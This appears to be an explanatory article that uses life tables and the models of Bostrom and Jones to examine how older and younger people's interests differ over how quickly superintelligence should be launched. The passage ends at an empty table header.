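# Generational conflict between older and younger people over the pace of AI

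## What older and younger people stand to gain or lose from faster AI

Faster AI means that people build more capable AI systems and put them into wide use sooner. This might bring medical advances in time to help people who are old now. It might also raise the chance of a disaster in which younger people would lose more years of life than older people. If both are true, older and younger people could have opposed interests in the same policy, which may be one of many reasons people disagree about the right pace.

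Speeding up work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would bring any medical benefits sooner, while slowing it down would give researchers more time to make it safe. A 25-year-old and an 80-year-old in the United States would have to live with the same choice, because nobody can launch superintelligence for one age group and withhold it from another.

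The strongest case for a conflict rests on how long each group can expect to live. An 80-year-old will more likely than not die of ordinary causes within ten years, so a treatment for ageing that arrives in fifteen will probably come too late, and a catastrophe would take only the few years they had left. A 25-year-old will almost certainly be alive in fifteen years, so they can wait for a safer system and still get nearly the whole benefit, and they would lose more than half a century if an early launch went wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes on such grounds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that, other things equal, older people should prefer an earlier launch than younger people should.

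### Years left at each age

Official death statistics can be used to quantify the positions of older and younger people. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the remaining life expectancy at each age, which is the average number of further years a person will live at current death rates, and the mortality hazard, which is the chance of dying within the next year. Its counts of survivors can also be used to calculate the chance of living through a wait. For example, dividing the number alive at 90 by the number alive at 80 gives an 80-year-old's chance of living ten more years.

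| Age | Remaining life expectancy (years) | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of living 10 more years | Chance of living 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| 25 | 55.0 | 0.09% (1 in 1,060) | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 0.22% (1 in 457) | 97.2% | 91.9% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 0.88% (1 in 114) | 88.1% | 66.6% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 4.62% (1 in 22) | 43.7% | 3.6% |

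The average 80-year-old has about a sixth as many years left as the average 25-year-old but is nearly fifty times as likely to die in the coming year. The chance of dying during a ten-year delay, and so missing the launch, is therefore about one in eighty for the 25-year-old and more than one in two for the 80-year-old.

These are period figures, which means Arias and colleagues apply 2024 death rates to a whole imagined lifetime, as if medicine and public safety would never change. If death rates keep falling for ordinary reasons, the 55.0 years given for a 25-year-old is probably too low, because someone that age has decades in which to benefit. The error is smaller for an 80-year-old, who has little time to benefit.

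Age is also only a rough guide to how many years a person has left. In the United States, a 25-year-old Asian woman can expect to live 63.2 more years, and a 25-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native man 45.0. This difference of 18.2 years is about the same as the difference in remaining life expectancy between the average 20-year-old and the average 40-year-old.

### Weighing a catastrophe against a longer life

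Catastrophe probability is the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone, or nearly everyone. No such launch has happened, so modellers can't estimate this chance from past records. They assume a value and then vary it.

Break-even risk is the catastrophe probability at which a person's expected remaining life is the same with AI as without it. Suppose someone has L₀ years left without AI and L₁ years left if a launch succeeds, and suppose a catastrophe kills at once. With a catastrophe probability of p, expected life with AI is (1 − p) × L₁. Setting that equal to L₀ gives:

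p = 1 − L₀ / L₁

If successful AI added ten years to everyone's life, the break-even risk would be 15% for the 25-year-old (55 remaining years against 65) and 52% for the 80-year-old (9.4 against 19.4). If AI instead doubled everyone's remaining years, the break-even risk would be 50% at every age and, on this measure, there would be no generational conflict. Having many years to lose does not by itself make a person more cautious, because the break-even risk depends on how many years AI would add relative to the years the person already expects to live.

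Break-even risk compares launching now with never launching. Most real choices are about when to launch, and for these the useful quantity is the optimal delay, which is the wait that gives a person the highest expected benefit, given that waiting makes AI safer. In an invented case, the probability of catastrophe is 20% today and ten years of safety work would halve it. The 25-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch and an 89% chance of living through the wait and then surviving the later launch. The 80-year-old also has an 80% chance with an immediate launch, but only a 39% chance with the delay. Even if ten years of work removed the danger completely, the 80-year-old's chance with the delay would reach only 44%.

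That comparison leaves out the years people live while they wait, which matter a lot to someone with few left. At 2024 death rates, an 80-year-old can expect to live about 7.3 years during a ten-year wait. Once those years are counted, an 80-year-old does better with an immediate launch only if success would bring more than about 18 further years of life, roughly double the present expectation. This assumes that success would bring the same number of further years whenever it came. The argument that older people should want speed therefore depends on a large medical benefit.

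A discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At a rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its full value. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance as of February 2026, sets 3.5% for most costs and benefits over the first thirty years and 1.5% for effects on health and life. A year of life thirty years from now therefore counts for 64% of a year today, compared with 36% if the 3.5% rate applied.

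Discounting shrinks the young person's stake more, because more of it lies far in the future. If each person were certain to live exactly their life expectancy, a constant annual discount rate of 1.5% would reduce the 25-year-old's 55 years to about 37 and the 80-year-old's 9.4 to about 8.7. The ratio between them would fall from nearly six to a little over four.

The choice of discount rate is not settled even for ordinary policy. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, recommended 3% for nearly all projects over the first thirty years and no separate rate for health. HM Treasury's 1.5% figure combines 0.5% for impatience with 1.0% for catastrophic risk, so a model of AI that already includes a probability of catastrophe could count the same kind of danger twice if it used the full figure.

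The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, this would prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is the group's total payment of $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) now sets the figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

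US agencies generally use the same value of a statistical life for people of every age. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission directed its analysts to also test a value for under-18s that was twice the adult one, but it withdrew that guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Its reasons included thin evidence and the oddity of halving the value when a person turns 18.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare money with the risk of death, but they derive it from small risks. That limits its use for weighing the higher income AI might bring against a large risk of death. EPA intends the measure for risk reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 a year. At $14.2 million per life, a person would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, which is plausible. By the same calculation, that person would pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1-in-10 risk, which is more than most people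 own.

All these measures concern people who are already alive. Bostrom contrasts the person-affecting view, which counts only their interests, with an impersonal view, which also counts those of future generations who may or may not come to exist. A dispute between living generations shows up most clearly on the person-affecting view. The impersonal view may include so many possible people that a difference of 45 years between two living people hardly affects the result.

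Ethicists disagree about whether an extra year of life counts equally for everyone alive today. Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. On the fair innings view, everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, so people who have not yet had one take priority.

### Interest, opinion and vote

Narrow self-interest, stated opinion and political behaviour are easy to confuse. Narrow self-interest is what is best for the length and quality of a person's own life, leaving out concern for others. Researchers can calculate it from death rates and assumptions about AI, without surveying anyone. Stated opinion is what a person tells a pollster. Political behaviour is action such as voting, donating or joining a campaign.

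An 80-year-old's self-interest, stated opinion and vote may not match. Suppose she is ill and only rapid AI progress could produce a cure, so her narrow self-interest favours speed. She may still tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, because she worries about her granddaughter or doubts that the cure will come. She may then vote for a candidate who wants faster AI because she likes the candidate's promises on pensions. None of this is irrational. Bostrom's reasons why stated preferences can differ from self-interest include affection for grandchildren, differing beliefs about the risk, misunderstanding, and wanting to give a respectable answer. Similarly, a 25-year-old with a dying parent may want faster AI for the parent's sake.

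A poll in which older and younger people agree would not prove that they have the same interests, and a model that predicts a conflict would not prove that anyone feels it. Votes are even harder to interpret, because voters weigh the pace of AI alongside taxes, health care, immigration and the candidates' character.

### Age effects and cohort effects

When surveys find a gap between old and young, its meaning depends on its cause. An age effect comes from how old people are, while a cohort effect comes from when they were born. Period effects come from events, such as a pandemic, that affect people of all ages at once.

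Marriage shows how age and cohort effects can mix. In every generation, young adults are less likely to be married than middle-aged people, which is an age effect. But today's young adults also marry less than earlier generations did when they were young. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* used US government surveys from 1962 to 2021 to estimate how many people aged 23 to 38 would be married if everyone shared the traits of a single generation, with age, survey year, sex, race and education held constant. The estimate was 38% for Millennials, born from 1981 to 1996, and 68% for people born in 1945 or earlier. That difference is a cohort effect, and it will not disappear as Millennials grow older.

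A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth year, because everyone aged 80 in 2026 was born around 1946. Pew Research Center recommends at least fifty years of data, long enough for several generations to pass through the same stages of life. No one has surveyed people about present-day AI for anywhere near that long.

The argument from death rates predicts an age effect. If it is right, people who are 25 today should come to favour speed as they grow old. If the old instead differ from the young because they grew up before the personal computer, death rates don't explain the gap, and it will fade as those generations die.

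### Length of life, work and wealth, political power

Age could shape a person's stake in the pace of AI through length of life, through work and wealth, and through political power.

The 25-year-old and the 80-year-old illustrate how faster AI could help or harm people by changing how long they live. Formal models can show which interests follow from which assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Estimates of the benefit's size and timing therefore have to come from forecasts of medical progress and records of how long new treatments take to reach patients. Studies of what people of different ages will pay or endure to avoid a risk of death show how much people actually care about the years at stake, which the models don't, though mostly for small, familiar dangers.

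Older and younger people would have different economic interests in AI even if it never cured a disease or threatened a life. A 25-year-old has some forty years of wages ahead, while an 80-year-old lives mainly on a pension, savings and perhaps a house. If AI replaces workers and raises profits, it hurts people who depend on wages and helps people who own shares. But young people could also gain more, because they would have longer to enjoy a richer economy. The evidence comes from employment records by age and occupation, surveys of household wealth and models of economic growth. The employment and wealth data cover only AI systems already in use, and superintelligence might affect jobs and wealth quite differently.

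If the interests of older and younger people do clash, political power determines whose prevail. Older people may have an advantage through their numbers, their turnout at elections or their hold on public office. Much depends on the median voter, whose position in the middle of the range of preferences wins a simple majority vote. Evidence on the balance of power includes opinion polls, election results, the ages of legislators, past policies that favoured one age group, and the record of courts and public bodies meant to protect the young. But the public may not decide the pace of AI. The economist Charles Jones points out, in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may accept gambles that the average person would refuse.

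## Models of how much AI risk a person should accept at each age

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which might kill the patient, who will die of the disease without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. His working paper turns the comparison into a series of models that count only the length and quality of the lives of people alive today.

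Most of his results are for an average person with 40 years left to live, and he gives none by age. The figures below for other ages and remaining lifespans are new calculations from his formulas.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch AI immediately or never. The most risk a person should accept is then the break-even risk, 1 − L₀/L₁, where L₀ is the years they have left without AI and L₁ is the years they would have left after a successful launch.

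Bostrom sets L₀ at 40, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age of people alive now. For L₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. He later said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

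With a benefit that large, age hardly changes the break-even risk, which is 96% for someone with 60 years left and 99% for someone with 15. If success adds only 20 years, the figures are 25% and 57%. A launch with a 40% chance of catastrophe would then shorten the younger person's life expectancy and lengthen the older person's.

This gap narrows if success also improves quality of life. If q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year before and after the launch, the break-even risk becomes 1 − (q₀ × L₀)/(q₁ × L₁). When success adds 20 years and makes every year twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 63% for the person with 60 years left and 79% for the person with 15.

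Unequal access to the longer life would again widen the gap between younger and older people. One reader of Bostrom's online version asked why the model gives everyone the longer life, when perhaps only billionaires would get it. If each person had a one-in-ten chance of the 1,400 years and otherwise lived a normal span, the break-even risk would be 69% for someone with 60 years left and 90% for someone with 15.

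### Choosing when to launch

The second model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Expected life then has two parts: the years a person lives while waiting, and the years after the launch multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch itself. The delay that makes the total as large as possible is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the optimal delay in years.
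- p₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch. The model keeps it constant, so it equals one divided by remaining life expectancy, or 0.025 for someone with 40 years left.
- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- r is the speed of safety progress. If the catastrophe probability falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 5% a year gives an r of 0.051.
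- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but the person might die before it happens. As the catastrophe probability shrinks, each further year of safety work removes less of it, while the yearly chance of dying stays the same. The best time to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the person's yearly risk of dying before the launch, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and r is the yearly rate of safety progress. For someone with 40 years left and safety progress of 5% a year, that threshold is 32%.

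Bostrom gives these optimal delays for a person with 40 years left:

| Yearly fall in catastrophe probability | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little in the first case and a short wait is enough in the second. A reader who rebuilt the model got the same results except for one misprinted figure. The delay for 95% risk and 1% progress should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

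The same formula gives longer delays for people with more years left to live. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, the optimal delay is about 15 years for someone with 60 years left and 9 years for someone with 40, while anyone with fewer than about 19 years left should want an immediate launch.

If the risk is 20% today and falls at the same rate, an immediate launch is best for anyone with fewer than about 73 years left to live, which is everyone except young children. In this version of the model, old and young people therefore agree at 20% risk, although they disagree at 50%.

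### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

The first of three complications Bostrom then adds is a discount rate on future years, which usually lengthens the delay. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years after the launch count as only 33 undiscounted years, so there is less reason to hurry.

A higher quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner, because waiting postpones a better life as well as a longer one. But even if that life were infinitely good, a person facing a high enough risk would still do better to wait, because safety work would raise their chance of reaching it.

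A higher discount rate always favours a later AI launch if quality of life would stay the same, but it can favour an earlier one if quality of life would improve greatly, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The table shows how these changes affect people with different amounts of time left, again assuming a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. The last row assumes no discounting and that success adds only 20 years.

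| Assumptions | 60 years left | 40 years left | 15 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | 15 years | 9 years | none |
| The same, discounted at 3% | 22 years | 15 years | 2 years |
| Discounted at 3%, life twice as good | 9 years | 6 years | none |
| Only 20 extra years, no discounting | 41 years | 30 years | 9 years |

The person with the most years left to live always prefers the longest delay. The size of the benefit affects the preferred delay more than discounting or quality of life does. If AI succeeds but adds only 20 years of life, even someone with 15 years left should wait for most of a decade.

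People may also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom models this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value in health economics studies. For someone with 40 years left who faces a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this raises the optimal delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

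Diminishing value also lowers the break-even risk. If success adds 20 years and each person would otherwise live exactly as long as expected, the break-even risk falls from 25% to 19% for someone with 60 years left and from 57% to 47% for someone with 15. The difference between them stays large.

### Replacing the constant hazard with real death rates

The timing formula gives a person the same chance of dying every year, so it overstates a young person's chance of dying during a wait. Under the formula, someone with 60 years left has a 1-in-60 chance of dying each year, and so a 28% chance of dying during a 20-year wait. In the 2024 US life table, a 20-year-old has about 60 years left but only a 2.5% chance of dying in the next 20. Most of their risk comes late in life, so they can wait for decades with little chance of dying first.

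A small change to the formula allows for this. If h is a person's current mortality hazard and p is the current probability of catastrophe, they should wait as long as h is below (m₁ + r × p)/(1 − p). This threshold falls as safety work continues, while h rises with age, so the best time to launch is when h reaches the threshold.

The next table compares the two methods when the probability of catastrophe falls by 5% a year. The figures based on real death rates are interpolated between the ages in the life table, so they could be off by a year or so.

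| Age | 50% risk today, constant hazard | 50% risk today, real death rates | 20% risk today, constant hazard | 20% risk today, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 years | 35 years | none | 28 years |
| 40 | 9 years | 23 years | none | 16 years |
| 60 | 2 years | 12 years | none | 4 years |
| 80 | none | 1 year | none | none |

Replacing the constant hazard with real death rates lengthens the optimal delay at most ages, and by far the most for the young. When the risk starts at 50%, the difference between the optimal delays for a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old grows from 15 years to 34. When it starts at 20%, an immediate launch is optimal for every age in the table under the constant-hazard model. With real death rates, it is still optimal for the 80-year-old, but the 20-year-old should wait 28 years.

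The constant hazard puts the 80-year-old's chance of dying at more than 10% a year, but the true figure for the coming year is 4.6%. In the 50% case, even the 80-year-old therefore gains from waiting a year, though the gain is tiny.

These delays greatly affect each person's chance of living to see a successful launch. If the risk today is 50%, an immediate launch gives everyone a 50% chance. A ten-year delay raises the 20-year-old's chance to 69% and lowers the 80-year-old's to 31%. With a twenty-year delay, the chances are 80% and 3%.

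Bostrom's results depend on medicine that can make old people young again. A successful launch then gives a 55-year-old the same 1,400 years as a 20-year-old, so the young lose nothing by ageing while they wait. If the treatments only stopped ageing, each person would keep the death rate of the age they had reached. A 20-year-old could then expect about 1,400 more years after a successful launch today, but only about 460 if it came when they were 40. Even with a 50% risk of failure, an immediate launch would give them an expected 700 years, compared with fewer than 400 if they waited 20 years.

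If AI stops ageing without reversing it, an 80-year-old would gain very little. They would have about 22 years left after a successful launch, so a 50% risk of dying from the launch brings their remaining life expectancy to about 11 years, compared with 9.4 if nobody ever launched. Young people may have the stronger interest in speed in this case.

### When old and young would disagree

Most of the disagreement between old and young disappears if the probability of catastrophe is very low, because neither group would gain much from a delay. If the risk is 1% today and falls by 5% a year, ten years of safety work would cut it by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than a 20-year-old's 0.9% chance of dying in those ten years.

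Fast safety progress also narrows the disagreement between young and old. If a 50% risk halved every year, the optimal delay at real death rates would be nine or ten years for a 20-year-old and about three for an 80-year-old, a gap of about seven years instead of 34.

Bostrom thinks the risk might fall quickly during a deliberate pause between building superintelligence and putting it into wide use. His more detailed model treats this pause separately from the time before superintelligence exists. He argues that researchers could learn most during the pause because they would have the real system to study and could use it to help with the work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, and later only a few percent, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

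If he is right, old and young people might agree on a short pause once a system is ready to test but still disagree about how quickly to get there. He offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical summary of his findings, but stresses that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. In many of his scenarios, speeding up the first stage is best, partly because the period of rapid safety progress then comes sooner. That result depends on assumed rates of progress and on his average person having 40 years left, so it does not settle what a 20-year-old should want.

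Tests could also help, because they would let people base the launch date on evidence instead of fixing it in advance. In another of his models, developers test the system repeatedly, launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. Old and young people could both gain from such tests, although the young would still want more of them before agreeing to a launch.

Older and younger people therefore disagree most when the probability of catastrophe is substantial, safety work reduces it steadily but slowly, and a successful launch would restore youth.

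### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites, that applies the same question to humanity as a whole. In the model, humanity faces some background chance of extinction each year, from nuclear war or engineered diseases for example. Superintelligence would end that danger if it worked and cause extinction if it failed. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of success falls to the background extinction rate.

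If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and the background extinction rate is 0.1%, humanity should launch the AI once its risk is down to about 1%. Binder noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival would use a higher background rate and so accept more risk. If people used their own chance of dying this year as the background rate, a 20-year-old would accept an AI risk of 0.7% and an 80-year-old about 30%.

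Binder also concluded that a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it reduced the risk just enough for a selfish decision-maker to launch when humanity would do better to wait. By the same reasoning, a discovery that cut the risk from 40% to 25% could lead a selfish 80-year-old in charge of the decision to launch at once, long before a 20-year-old would agree.

An informal post on an effective altruism forum compared launching AI now, with a 50% risk of extinction, to launching it in 70 years, with a 1% risk. It argued that a selfish 55-year-old might choose to launch now because they would otherwise die of old age within a few decades, while someone who cared about all future generations would find that choice abhorrent.

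But this example doesn't really divide the old from the young. At 2024 US death rates, even a 20-year-old has only about a 26% chance of living another 70 years, so the coin flip gives them a better chance of benefiting from AI than waiting does. A delay that long mostly helps people not yet born. Living generations disagree most about delays of ten to forty years, which young people can expect to survive but old people can't.

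### Concern for relatives

Bostrom treats age as one of several sources of disagreement. He writes that, other things equal, people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should prefer earlier dates than people who are satisfied and secure, so a sick 30-year-old may want faster AI development than a healthy 65-year-old. In his account, people with higher discount rates should also prefer earlier dates, as should people for whom extra years lose their value more slowly.

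He also acknowledges that people care about others. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild with decades to live, but the grandchild might accept an earlier one for her sake, and young adults might do the same for their parents. He concludes that concern for relatives is "roughly a wash", and he finds it unclear whether old or young people have more friends who care about them.

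That may be right about the average date people would choose, but concern for relatives would still reduce the conflict. If an 80-year-old and her 20-year-old grandchild faced a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, and each considered only their own interests, their preferred dates would be 34 years apart. If each valued the other's chance of benefiting as much as their own, both would choose the same date, about five years from now. If they cared about each other, but less than that, their preferred dates would differ by less than 34 years.

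Bostrom offers no data on whether the two kinds of concern are equally strong. Old people without grandchildren and young people whose grandparents have died would have less reason to compromise.

Concern for people not yet born has a much larger effect, and it always favors a longer delay. One of Bostrom's readers reran his timing model assuming people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay for someone with 40 years left rose from 8 months to 11 years. That person could still expect 1,008 years of life, down from 1,120. Wherever the original table had an immediate launch, the new optimum was a delay of at least four years.

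The example understates how much people would give up, because 10% of 1,120 years is more than a normal lifetime. But it shows that the results are fragile. When a successful launch is worth more than a thousand years, small differences in expected life lead to large differences in launch timing, and a modest concern for others could matter more than a person's age.

### Objections and replies

Several critics thought the paper's person-affecting view left out too much. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, or a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences and said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working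 out what each part implies.

Another critic wrote that the paper suited someone over 60 with cancer and no family better than it suited "existing people". Taken literally, this is unfair, since an American with 40 years left is about 41. But the complaint has some merit, because the model assumes the same risk of death every year. It gives a person with 40 years left a 2.5% annual chance of dying, starting immediately, and Americans do not face that risk until their seventies. The model therefore treats waiting as about as dangerous for a middle-aged person as it really is for someone thirty years older.

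Another objection concerns what the 97% figure means. Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that the launch-or-never test then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that almost anyone would find the second option horrifying, and that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

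Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. The test ignores how the benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, so he then built other models. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results were the same. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes.

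His reply limits what can be concluded from any break-even risk, including those calculated here for each age. If someone with 15 years left has a break-even risk of 57%, a launch at any lower risk would lengthen that person's expected life. It does not follow that they should accept the risk on everyone else's behalf, let alone that anyone may impose it on a person with 60 years left.

The same reader wondered whether the model would postpone a launch forever, since a three-year wait recommended today might be recommended again next year if the average living person still had 40 years left. It would not, because safety work lowers the risk in the meantime while the threshold for launching stays the same. After one year, the remaining wait would be two years.

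Bostrom also notes that if the people who control the decision always come from a group that gains by waiting decades, each new set of decision-makers may postpone the launch again. A 20-year-old's chance of dying this year is already about 1 in 1,400, the level the model assumes after a successful launch. If only 20-year-olds ever made the decision, and cared only about their own length of life, they would never launch while any risk remained.

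The last major objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. A critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from weaker AI, will extend life in the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom's paper does consider what would follow if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people alive today could expect to survive that long. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be no greater than their current risk of dying during a wait of less than ten years.

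In other scenarios, mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence is ready to launch. With a 3% discount rate, the optimal pause gets longer, but not dramatically, because people would still be impatient for a better life and most of the safety gains would come early. The pause can become much longer with a 1.5% discount rate and a high initial risk.

In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, though he gave no probability for it and said progress has been slow so far. He said cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, would be another good reason, but he doubted that many people would choose it. If cryonics worked and old people did choose it, they would lose less by dying during a delay and so have less reason to oppose it.

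The effect of better medicine would depend on a person's age and when the treatment arrived. A treatment that arrived in five years could help an 80-year-old wait longer for AI, which would bring the preferences of old and young closer together. One that arrived in thirty years would give a 20-year-old another reason to wait, but it would almost certainly come too late for the 80-year-old, whose best hope would still be an early launch.

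## Growth models that weigh income and longer life against extinction

Bostrom's models count years of life and their quality but leave out money. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones first asks how much extinction risk society should accept in return for much faster economic growth, then adds the possibility that AI also helps people live longer. The equations and figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

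### How much extra income is worth

Jones measures a person's well-being in a given year with a standard formula from economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

- c is consumption, meaning what the person spends on goods and services that year. The US average today counts as 1.
- γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call it curvature or relative risk aversion.
- ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which scores zero.

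Jones sets ū using the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old American's life is worth $10 million and they have 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

With γ = 2, this gives u = 7 − 1/c. For today's average American, u is 6. Doubling their consumption raises u to 6.5, doubling it again raises u to 6.75, and infinite consumption would raise u only to 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore make a year of life just one-sixth better, or one-twelfth better with γ = 3.

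When γ = 1, well-being has no ceiling. The formula becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich the person already is.

In Jones's simplest model, society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly risk of causing extinction, and society must decide how long to run it. The best choice depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1, it is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With γ = 2, it is to run the AI for four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all, even with γ = 1.

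### The largest risk worth taking

In Jones's richer model, an imagined social planner, who adds up the well-being of everyone now and in the future, chooses whether to launch the AI or never use it. Launching it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, followed by faster growth if humanity survives.

The planner compares total well-being without AI, U₀, with total well-being after a successful launch, U₁. The launch is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, where δ is the risk of extinction. The largest acceptable risk is therefore:

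δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

This has the same form as the break-even risk, with well-being in place of years of life. When γ = 2, each total is proportional to:

7 / (d + m) − 1 / (d + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and d is the discount rate minus the birth rate. The planner subtracts the birth rate because new people add to future well-being.

Jones sets d at 1%, the death rate at 1% and growth without AI at 2%, which gives a total of 325. Raising growth to 10% lifts the total to about 342, so the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the total reaches 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

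| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite income. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. If γ is 2 or 3, the planner would accept only a small risk, even for infinite income.

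In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far lower figures. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year without lengthening lives, and they discount at 3%. Their planner would accept a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction with γ = 1.5, and about 0.001% with γ = 2.

Much of the difference comes from their choice to score a life at bare subsistence as zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so in their formula, consuming more adds almost nothing. Jones instead fits his formula to what Americans will pay for safety, which seems a better guide to how they would trade money against the risk of death. But in both models, income alone cannot justify a large risk when γ is 2.

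### Why longer life justifies more risk

Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk because each changes a person's chance of being alive in a given year. A person who faces a 1% yearly risk of ordinary death and a 1% yearly risk of extinction is about as likely to survive the year as someone who faces a 2% risk of ordinary death alone. Extra income loses most of its value when the formula converts it into well-being, while an extra year of life adds a full year of well-being.

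Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy in this model, from 100 years to 200. Without discounting, that alone would justify a 50% risk of extinction. Jones's planner would accept a much smaller risk because many of the extra years lie far in the future. With d at 1%, the extra years raise the discounted length of life by only a third, from 50 years to 67, which would justify a 25% risk. Faster income growth accounts for most of the remaining four percentage points in the γ = 2 case.

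Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk when AI only raises income, but increases it when AI also extends life. When Jones lowers d to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite income with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in d raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

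### Adding age to the equations

The planner in Jones's model has no age. No growth model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to calculate acceptable extinction risk separately for each age group. Bostrom's timing model comes closest because it includes remaining life expectancy, but it leaves out economic growth.

Jones's equations can give a rough answer for an individual if m is set to that person's mortality rate and the birth rate is set to zero. The table shows new calculations with γ = 2, a year of life worth six years of consumption, and a discount rate of 1%. The figures for people with 60 and 15 years left assume a constant chance of dying each year, as Jones does. The figures for ages 20 and 80 use death rates estimated from the 2024 US life table.

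| What a successful launch brings | 60 years left | 15 years left | Age 20, real death rates | Age 80, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
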